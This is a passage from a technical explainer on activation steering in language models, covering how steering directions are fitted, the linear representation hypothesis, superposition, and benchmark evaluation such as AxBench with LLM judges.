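# Steering directions and manifolds in language models: how they are chosen, fitted and validated

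## What a steering direction is

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes internally as it produces text, without changing its trained weights or the prompt. In the most common form, a researcher adds one fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state partway through the computation. This shifts the output towards, for example, a more positive tone or the subject of weddings. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, treat steering as a form of model adaptation alongside prompting and fine-tuning (further training on new examples). They distinguish it from the other two because the change is local and can be reversed by no longer adding the vector.

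A steering vector's direction determines what it pushes the model towards, and its length determines how strongly. Most of the effort goes into finding the direction.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, using a table learned in training. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

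*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how layers pass on their results, which is important for steering. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer for one token, so a prompt of 20 tokens in a model of 48 layers produces 960 activations. Each activation contains 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in GPT-2-XL and up to tens of thousands in large models.

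A vector that a researcher adds to the stream therefore reaches the later layers by the same route as a layer's own output. This layout is also why researchers look for directions rather than single meaningful numbers. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the seventh number in an activation, for example, to mean anything by itself. A concept is more likely to lie along a direction that combines many of the numbers.

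Layers process their inputs non-linearly, so doubling the added vector may not double its effect. The additive layout also doesn't guarantee that a particular vector will change behaviour as intended, so researchers have to measure this each time.

### Adding a vector, and the alternatives

The basic operation is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation, v the steering vector, α the steering strength and h′ the activation that the next layer receives. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives v a length of exactly 1, so that α alone sets the size of the push. Other papers leave v at whatever length it came out, and a strength of 5 in one paper can then be a very different push from a strength of 5 in another.

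Suppose an activation has three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the steering direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With α = 5, the added vector is αv = (3, 4, 0), and the steered activation is h′ = (5, 3, 0.5). The dot product h·v, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers, measures how much of v an activation contains. It is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 before steering and 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 afterwards. The component along v has risen by α, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. A real intervention does the same with thousands of numbers, at a chosen layer and for chosen tokens, and the remaining layers run on the result.

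There are other ways to edit an activation. Projection removes the component along v and leaves the rest. Clamping sets that component to a chosen value. Replacement substitutes a different activation, usually an average of activations from other inputs. Rotation turns the activation towards v while keeping its length.

| Operation | Formula, with v of length 1 | Result for h = (2, −1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
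| Addition, α = 5 | h′ = h + αv | (5, 3, 0.5) |
| Removal by projection | h′ = h − (h·v)v | (1.76, −1.32, 0.5) |
| Clamping to c = 3 | h′ = h + (c − h·v)v | (3.56, 1.08, 0.5) |
| Replacement by h\* | h′ = h\* | h\* |
| Rotation all the way onto v | h′ = (length of h) × v | (1.37, 1.83, 0) |

Addition is by far the most popular of these methods, according to *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers. It has two drawbacks. First, it pushes every token equally, including tokens whose activations already have plenty of v in them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) addresses this with a kind of clamp that moves activations to a target value only if they are on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary. Second,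 addition changes the activation's length, from 2.3 to 5.9 in the example above, and later layers may rarely have received activations that long. Rotation avoids this, and a simpler remedy is to rescale the activation to a normal length after the addition.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in the formula promises that adding v will do anything intelligible. That expectation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The intuition goes back to word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) break the hypothesis into two tenets. Concepts combine by addition: if a text involves several concepts, its activation is the sum of their vectors. And intensity is length: the more strongly a concept is present, the longer its vector,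 with the direction unchanged. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts both into one formula, which written out is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a unit vector for one concept, and each a is the amount of that concept. If the formula holds, steering works almost by definition, because adding αv₁ to h changes a₁ to a₁ + α and leaves every other amount unchanged. The activation becomes the one the model would have had for a text with more of concept 1.

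In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts this way. Counterexamples weigh against the strong version. Steering needs only the weak version, but the concept being steered must be represented as a direction in the model being used, at the layer where the vector is added. The survey argues that a claim about linearity is well defined only if it specifies the concept, model, layer and dataset.

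Whether a concept appears to be linearly encoded also depends on how it is defined. The survey describes an experiment on a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe, a linear classifier that reads a property from activations, could tell white pieces from black with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers instead used a probe to tell the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99 percent, showing that the model did encode the board linearly.

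Real directions also don't fit the formula exactly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists directions that drift from layer to layer, intensities that level off, and directions that are not quite at right angles.

### Superposition

That last defect is probably unavoidable, because models appear to represent far more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It found 13 million features, which are roughly what this section calls concepts. These seemed to be only a fraction of the total, because the dictionary had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model, Claude, could answer questions about individual coffee shops there. Chris Olah of Anthropic guessed from this that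 at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how such crowding can work by training tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. It causes interference, since one active concept registers faintly as several others, but the interference is tolerable because rare concepts seldom occur together.

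Because of interference, steering along even a perfectly identified direction has side effects. Five directions spaced evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a push of 10 units along one raises the reading along each neighbour by 3.1 and lowers the reading along each of the other two by 8.1. The effect on any one direction is usually much smaller in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions among the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2-XL typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/40 in magnitude, so the same push along one would change the reading along the other by about a quarter of a unit. But the push can affect a great many other concepts, and the directions of related concepts may be much closer together than random ones. The side effects also grow in proportion to α.

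### When the shape is not a line

Some concepts have values with an order or layout, and a single direction describes them poorly. The days of the week are the standard example. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that activations for the seven days lie around a circle, in calendar order, in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. This circle is an example of a manifold, a curve or surface of few dimensions, possibly bent, that a set of activations lies near.

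A circle is more than two directions taken together, according to a test from Engels and colleagues. They count a shape as irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into coordinates that vary independently, or into parts that never occur at once. Latitude and longitude, for example, would split. A circle is irreducible because a point's position along one axis restricts where it can be along the other.

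Anthropic's two tenets still hold for the weekday circle, as its update points out. The circle can still add to other concepts, and a line from the origin through "Tuesday" is still a direction along which there can be more or less Tuesday. A steering vector can therefore be used to push towards Tuesday. Curvature matters when the aim is to move from one value to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the seven centroids, each the average activation of all examples that share one value. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points along either the curve or a straight line between two days. Along the curve, the model's answers moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop, probability jumped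 between days that are not neighbours.

It is less clear whether the parts of the curve between the days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for inputs that would land there, such as times of day or uncertainty between two days, and found essentially none. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than a continuous ring.

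### Where the method came from

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) used gradient descent to find, for each sentence in a set, one vector that would make a frozen copy of the smallest GPT-2 produce exactly that sentence. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers, scoring above 99 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a target text and gives 100 for a match, but failed at the very end of the network, scoring below 7. A vector fitted to one sentence reveals little about concepts, but they also used such vectors to build a direction for sentiment. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added the difference to the vectors of new sentences. Adding it at a strength of 1 left "the desserts were very bland" unchanged, while a strength of 1.5 changed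 "very bland" to "very tasty".

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found steering directions without optimisation. They ran GPT-2-XL on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model processed a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a wedding vector at the best layer, more than 90 percent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it. The GPT-2-XL work first appeared as a forum post, which LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page dates to 13 May 2023.

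In October 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading a concept from activations and controlling it. They warned that what works for reading may not work for control.

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023; usually cited in later work as Rimsky et al., 2024) averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the answer letter that showed a behaviour and once in the letter that showed its opposite, so most irrelevant differences cancelled out. The researchers then added the average difference at every token after the user's prompt.

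The same steering method, applied at the same layer of Llama 2 13B Chat, gave strong control over hallucination (asserting made-up facts) but hardly any over sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them). Adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. For sycophancy, the probability was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted, so adding the vector slightly reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase.

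### The choices in fitting a direction

The recipe has stayed short. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) subtracts one average activation from another, scales the result to length 1 and adds it at layer 40 for every token, with a run at α = 0 as a control. Each part of such a recipe is a choice, and the choices come in roughly this order:

1. What will count as success. This means a score for the behaviour and a score for damage to everything else, both fixed before any fitting.
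2. Which examples to use. A contrast set needs examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not, and some should stay out of the fit as held-out data for the final test.
3. How to get a direction from them. The simplest options are the difference in means, a principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) and the weights of a linear probe. Gradient descent can instead search for a vector that produces the wanted output, and SAEs and related methods look for candidate directions without any labels.
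4. Where to apply the vector and how strongly. The layer, the token positions and the strength together make up the operating point.
5. Whether a straight direction is enough, or the concept calls for a curved path.
6. Which controls to run. A random vector of the same length, for instance, shows how much of the effect any push would have had.
7. How to repeat the work on a larger model. The old vector will not generally carry over, because another model's activations have their own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions.

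## Deciding how success will be scored

To find a steering vector, a researcher tries several layers, a range of strengths and often more than one fitting method, then keeps the combination that scores best. The score therefore determines most of the other choices. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues used one score, measured on validation data, to choose layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of Qwen 1.5 14B Chat for all 40 of their datasets. A different score could have led them to different layers. A researcher who picks the score after seeing the results can usually find one that makes their vector look good.

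Searching for the best layer and strength also makes the winner look better than it is. If a vector has no effect and random error moves each measured score by about 0.1 (one standard deviation), the best of 14 strengths will appear, on average, to improve the score by about 0.17. To avoid this bias, researchers can choose the layer and strength on one set of examples, freeze them, and report the score on held-out data.

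In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose settings on validation questions, froze them, and tested them on held-out questions for seven behaviours in four models, with no second attempt when a frozen setting failed. Over 109 frozen settings, the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the held-out ones, so the search had barely inflated the measured gain. But Raj had between 68 and 300 validation questions for each behaviour, and a search over a handful of examples would be much more likely to inflate it. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is stricter still, keeping one fixed setting across all its ordinary tests and stress tests.

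### The logit difference and steerability

The cheapest score needs no generated text. The model reads a question with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour, and the researcher checks which letter it is about to write. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw number, the token's logit. The score is

m = logit of the desired answer − logit of the undesired answer

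A positive m means the model leans towards the behaviour. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the desired answer so the vector would not simply encode the letter "A".

If only the two answers count, the probability of the desired one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is its logit minus the other answer's. Panickssery and colleagues reported this probability for Llama 2. Tan and colleagues preferred the logit difference because it is likely to respond more linearly to changes in activations. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so the same change in m changes the probability less when one answer is already much more likely than the other.

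To get from single scores to a measure of the vector, they computed the average m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results by least squares. The slope of that line is the vector's steerability. Take a smaller case with three strengths:

| Strength | Average m | Probability for a question with this m |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

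Because the strengths average to zero, the slope is the sum of strength times m, divided by the sum of the squared strengths:

steerability = (−1 × −0.5 + 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.1) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 1.6 / 2 = 0.8

Each extra unit of strength moves the model about 0.8 logits towards the desired answer, which multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.2. A negative slope would mean that increasing the strength makes the desired answer less likely.

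Slopes can be compared fairly only between vectors of equal length, because a longer vector shifts the activations further at the same strength. The points are worth plotting too, because the slope summarises a curve that may not be straight. Averages of −0.5, 1.1 and 1.1 would also give a slope of 0.8, even though increasing the strength from 0 to 1 did not raise the average.

The measure remains in use, partly because it is quick to compute. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed it layer by layer for 38 datasets in six models, which would have taken a lot of computation with generated text. They note that they did not test whether the steered models still wrote fluently.

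### What a multiple-choice average leaves out

A steerability of 0.8 could mean that the logit difference rises by 0.8 per unit of strength on every question. It could also mean that the difference rises by 2 on 60 percent of questions and falls by 1 on the other 40 percent, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Mixed results like this are common. Tan and colleagues computed the slope for each question and found several datasets in which almost half the inputs moved away from the desired answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) compared vectors from several types of training prompt. All of them raised the average logit difference, but 29 to 43 percent of samples moved the wrong way. The contrast set partly explains this.

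The unreliability of steering is easy to report. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* subtracts the unsteered score m from the steered one for each question. It uses the average difference to measure the size of the effect and the share of differences below zero to measure its unreliability.

Multiple-choice results may not carry over to free text. The logit difference covers only a single token, so steering can make one answer letter more likely without changing how the model writes. Pres, Ruis and colleagues gave an early example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024). They used Panickssery's method to try to make a model more corrigible, meaning more willing to accept correction from people. The method worked on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model answered in its own words.

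Raj tested this on three behaviours in all four models, with 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded each response from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without labels showing which responses came from a steered model. Raj had already chosen the settings using multiple-choice questions and kept them fixed for this test.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
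|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy behaved as the multiple-choice results would suggest. For hallucination, the grade rose whether Raj added the vector or subtracted it. Raj also dropped 12 of the 288 sets of responses because a model kept generating text without stopping, a failure that a multiple-choice test could not have revealed. Raj did not check the grader against human ratings, so the small differences in the table may not mean much, but the hallucination vector clearly did not give control in both directions.

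The evidence is more reassuring for comparing fitting methods. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions and on free text graded by GPT-4, and the difference in means did best on most tasks. Multiple-choice questions seem reasonable for narrowing a long list of candidates, but if the vector is meant to change what a model writes, the final choice should be based on the text it generates.

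### AxBench: grading free text

A search over many concepts and steering strengths produces too much text for people to grade, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, grade it. The most influential test of this kind is AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), and many later comparisons reuse its data or grading scheme.

AxBench covers four sites, where a site is one layer of one model. They are layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both instruction-tuned open models from Google. Each site has 500 concepts. Each concept is a short description, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment", taken from the labels that an automated system gave to the entries of an SAE dictionary.

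Every concept comes with 144 training examples, half of which show the concept:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decides whether the concept belongs to text, code or mathematics.
2. For the 72 positive examples, the researchers draw random instructions of that genre, and GPT-4o-mini writes a response to each that works the concept in.
3. For the 72 negative examples, they draw instructions from all three genres and let the model they plan to steer respond normally. All concepts share these examples, which saves money. The data for one concept costs less than a cent.

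The benchmark also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text, and it includes hard negatives in this test. GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, keeps those with a second, unrelated meaning, and writes responses that use them in that sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money. A detector that had only learned to recognise the word "bank" would wrongly report that the concept is present. Hard negatives are not used in training or in the steering score.

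To score steering, Wu and colleagues have the model answer ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of everyday requests, in up to 128 tokens each. They try 14 steering strengths, choose the best for each concept on five of the instructions, and report the score on the other five. GPT-4o-mini uses separate prompts to grade each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. When Wu and colleagues asked for a single grade covering all three, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. Without a fluency grade, a model could score well with disconnected fragments about the right topics.

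The final score is the harmonic mean of the grades,

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

with a score of 0 if any grade is 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. An ordinary average would give 1.67 and 1.33, so a response that ignored the instruction completely would lose only a third of the marks.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-9B had to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". When steered with a prompt, the model wrote a warm but accurate explanation, which scored 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other criteria, for an overall score of 1.5. When steered with an SAE vector, it began "Natural selection was a resounding success!" and then described the species as attendees at an event. This response scored 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 1.2.

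### How the methods ranked

These are the average steering scores that Wu and colleagues reported, out of a possible 2:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
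| LoRA (trained low-rank changes to weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE vector, chosen by its label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE vector, chosen on the training examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
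| LAT (principal component of differences between random pairs) | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to make positive responses likelier | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

Responses steered with the difference in means scored 0.239 on average. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least three quarters of these responses scored 0.

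Prompting is the most important baseline here, because anyone can do it without access to the model's activations. AxBench uses a fairly strong version, in which a language model writes a detailed instruction, sometimes with examples, to bring the concept into every response. This instruction goes before the user's request. Prompting scored higher on the larger model, at about 1.07 compared with about 0.7 on the smaller one, while the score for the difference in means hardly changed. If a steering vector does worse than a prompt, there has to be another reason to use it, such as a strength that the user can adjust smoothly.

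The table also shows why the score has to match the purpose. The linear probe nearly tied for first place on the detection task, averaging 0.940 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it came second from last at steering. Tuning may explain part of this gap. To save computing time, the researchers chose the training settings for the probe and the other trained vectors by their detection results, so those methods might have steered better with settings chosen for steering.

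### What has changed since

Newer methods have beaten prompting on AxBench's score. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods at layer 20 of the same two models. It used AxBench's grading but new training examples, so its numbers are not exactly comparable with the 2025 table. One method that beat prompting was A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026). A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a steering prompt, acting at every layer and varying its strength from token to token.

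A-PSR's advantage came from the concept grade. On 50 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, it raised that grade by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered the instruction grade by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. A-PSR is therefore the better choice for someone who mainly wants the concept to appear, but perhaps not if they also need the question answered. When Yang and colleagues added a wider range of side-effect tests, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage. The plain difference in means raised the concept grade by only 0.31.

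Other work has changed what the benchmark tests. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge and the harmonic mean but added concepts that the steering method never saw in training. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines after all. It also uses the concept grade alone to check whether an SAE vector has the right label, because the combined score depends partly on the model's capability.

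*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts, which are labels from SAEs, are often very fine-grained and follow no order of topic or generality, and that AxBench draws its test instructions at random instead of designing them for each concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The ranking is therefore good evidence of how well methods make a model mention rental equipment while it answers an unrelated question, but weaker evidence of how well they control traits such as sycophancy, which depend on how the model treats the user.

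### How far to trust the judge

Wu and colleagues checked their judge against people in a small test that Yang and colleagues describe. Five people each graded 30 steered responses. The correlation between the judge and the people was 0.58, and the correlation among the people themselves was 0.57. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but they did not agree very closely, so a single grade is noisy. Random noise mostly cancels out over the 2,500 responses behind each score in the table (500 concepts with five instructions each), but a bias that affects every response does not.

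*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) reviews several judge biases, including a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to answer order, and lenient grading. AxBench avoids order effects by grading each response alone, and reduces length bias by capping responses at 128 tokens. Its judge could still grade leniently, which would raise the scores of methods whose outputs mention the concept clumsily.

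The judge's setup also affects how reliable its grades are. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that the written criteria were critical to reliability, and that judges agreed better with people when the judges' answers were sampled with some randomness. Asking the judge to reason first added little once the criteria were clear. But Wu and colleagues found that asking for an explanation before the grade helped a great deal, perhaps because their criteria give only a short phrase for each grade. They also ran the judge with random sampling, while Yang and colleagues turned it off, so even two studies with the same judge and nearly the same prompts may grade differently.

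Replacing the judge model seems to change methods' scores more than their ranking. *MetaSteer* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the same responses under AxBench's scheme. Some judges gave higher scores than others, but they ranked the methods similarly. Scores from papers with different judges are therefore not comparable, but rankings within a paper are fairly reliable unless all the judges share the same bias.

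Judges are also better at some questions than others. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two of its authors reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's grades for 100 steered texts. They agreed with 99 percent of its judgements on sentiment and 97 percent on topic, but only 73 percent on fluency. These figures may be too high, since the reviewers marked whether they agreed with a grade instead of giving their own. The weakness on fluency is a problem for AxBench, because its harmonic mean lets one doubtful grade change the overall score substantially. If the concept and instruction grades are both 2, lowering fluency from 2 to 1 reduces the score from 2 to 1.5, and lowering it to 0 reduces the score to 0.

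## Choosing the examples a direction is fitted on

A difference-in-means vector reflects every average difference between the two sides of the contrast set. If the polite examples are also longer than the rude ones, the vector may push towards longer answers as well as politer ones. The target behaviour should therefore be the only consistent difference between the two sides.

### Paired answers, opposed instructions and generated texts

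Much steering work uses two answers to the same question. Bhattarai and Alhanai used a dataset on agreeableness in which a prompt asks whether the model would say "It's important to treat others with kindness and compassion", and offers (A) Yes and (B) No. The researcher appends (A) to make the positive example and (B) to make the negative one, then records the activation at the answer. Attention has already brought information from the question into that activation, so it can reflect what choosing the answer means.

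Researchers can instead put the contrast in an instruction before the question. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, wrote five instructions that called for a behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for something neutral, then combined each with 20 questions to get 200 examples. With this kind of set, researchers often record the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it writes its first word. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses this position with about 50 pairs per behaviour, all built from one template. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, produced 800 training pairs with even less writing by inserting two contrasting words into template sentences.

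Sets of generated texts, such as AxBench's responses with and without a concept, suit concepts that could appear anywhere in a passage, because the researcher can average the activations over all the tokens of each text rather than relying on a single token.

Prompt format seems to matter less than one might expect. Braun and colleagues, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven formats that differed in whether the prompt included an answer, an instruction or five demonstrations. They tested all the vectors on the same plain questions, and no format was clearly best. Yet vectors fitted to the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Two almost perpendicular vectors can therefore raise the score by similar amounts, so a good score doesn't show that a vector is the only direction for a behaviour.

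### Differences that enter by accident

Tan and colleagues assigned the answer letters at random to keep the letter "A" out of the vector, but this balances the letters only approximately. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) balances them exactly by presenting every question with its answers in both orders and averaging the results.

The words "Yes" and "No" cause the same problem, and *TopoSteer* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Let b be the part of a pair's difference that comes from the behaviour, and t the part that comes from answering "Yes" instead of "No". A pair whose positive answer is "Yes" contributes b + t, and one whose positive answer is "No" contributes b − t. If 70 percent of the positive answers are "Yes", the average is

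0.7(b + t) + 0.3(b − t) = b + 0.4t

Only an exactly even split removes t completely. A random split of 250 pairs typically leaves about 6 percent of it, which could still matter if t is much longer than b. Researchers can also estimate t as half the difference between the two groups' averages and subtract it, but this works only if the behaviour's contribution is the same on average in both groups.

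Contrasting a model's correct answers with its mistakes is riskier. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task where the model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If most mistakes fall in one class, the vector mainly captures a preference for one label. Steering with a principal component instead of a difference in means did not help, and it reduced accuracy on the statements that did follow to 44.2 percent. The paper suggests balancing the correct and incorrect answers within each class.

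A skewed mix of topics can do as much damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared example sets of equal size for ten AxBench concepts, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single topic cluster. With the skewed set, the score of a vector centred on the average of all examples fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849. Using the known topic labels to remove the topic component gave a score of 0.583, so the extra topic content seems to account for most of the loss. Matching the topics beforehand avoids the problem, and matching text lengths is a sensible precaution for the same reason.

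Some accidental differences are harder to anticipate. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) tested a contrast direction meant to reduce social bias on questions where the model could answer "unknown". Adding the direction at a strength of 8 raised the rate of "unknown" answers by 7 percentage points and cut accuracy on questions with a clear answer from 48.3 to 45.8 percent. The direction was almost perpendicular to the one that changed which group the model preferred. The apparent reduction in bias came mainly from the model choosing a group less often.

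### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even a carefully balanced set can produce an unreliable vector. Braun and colleagues fitted vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 training questions and 500 test questions for each. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of test questions overall, ranging from 3 percent for the most reliable dataset to 50 percent for the least reliable.

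Tan and colleagues had already found that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model, and that accidental biases explain part of the variation between inputs. Braun and colleagues looked for a cause in the activations. For each training pair, they subtracted the negative activation from the positive one and measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector. The average over all pairs is the directional agreement:

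agreement = average of (μ · dᵢ) / (|μ| |dᵢ|)

Here dᵢ is the difference for pair i, μ is the average of these differences, and the bars mean length.

Suppose one set has two pairs, with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. Another set has differences (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which points in the same direction, but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. The second average is mostly a compromise between two quite different changes, so it may not work well for either input.

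The pair differences pointed in similar directions in the most steerable datasets but were scattered in the least steerable ones, where some were perpendicular to the steering vector. When the differences agreed more, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. The same was true when the positive and negative activations were better separated. When the researchers projected the activations onto the line through the two groups' averages, the groups formed tight clusters for easily steered behaviours and overlapped for the others.

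Low agreement could mean that the examples are poor, or that the model has no single direction for the behaviour. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, favours the second explanation. In the comparison of formats, datasets that steered badly in one format tended to steer badly in the others, which gives this explanation some support. But all the formats used the same questions, so poor questions could also explain the pattern. A researcher can check by writing new questions. If agreement remains low, a single vector may be unsuitable for the behaviour.

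### The signal-to-noise ratio

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested more widely whether such measures predict steerability, using 38 multiple-choice datasets (26 on personas, five on truthfulness and seven on safety) and six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted each vector on half of a dataset and measured its steerability on the other half, as the slope of the logit difference against steering strength.

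One of their measures, mean alignment, is the directional agreement described above. The other main one is the signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = |μ|² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

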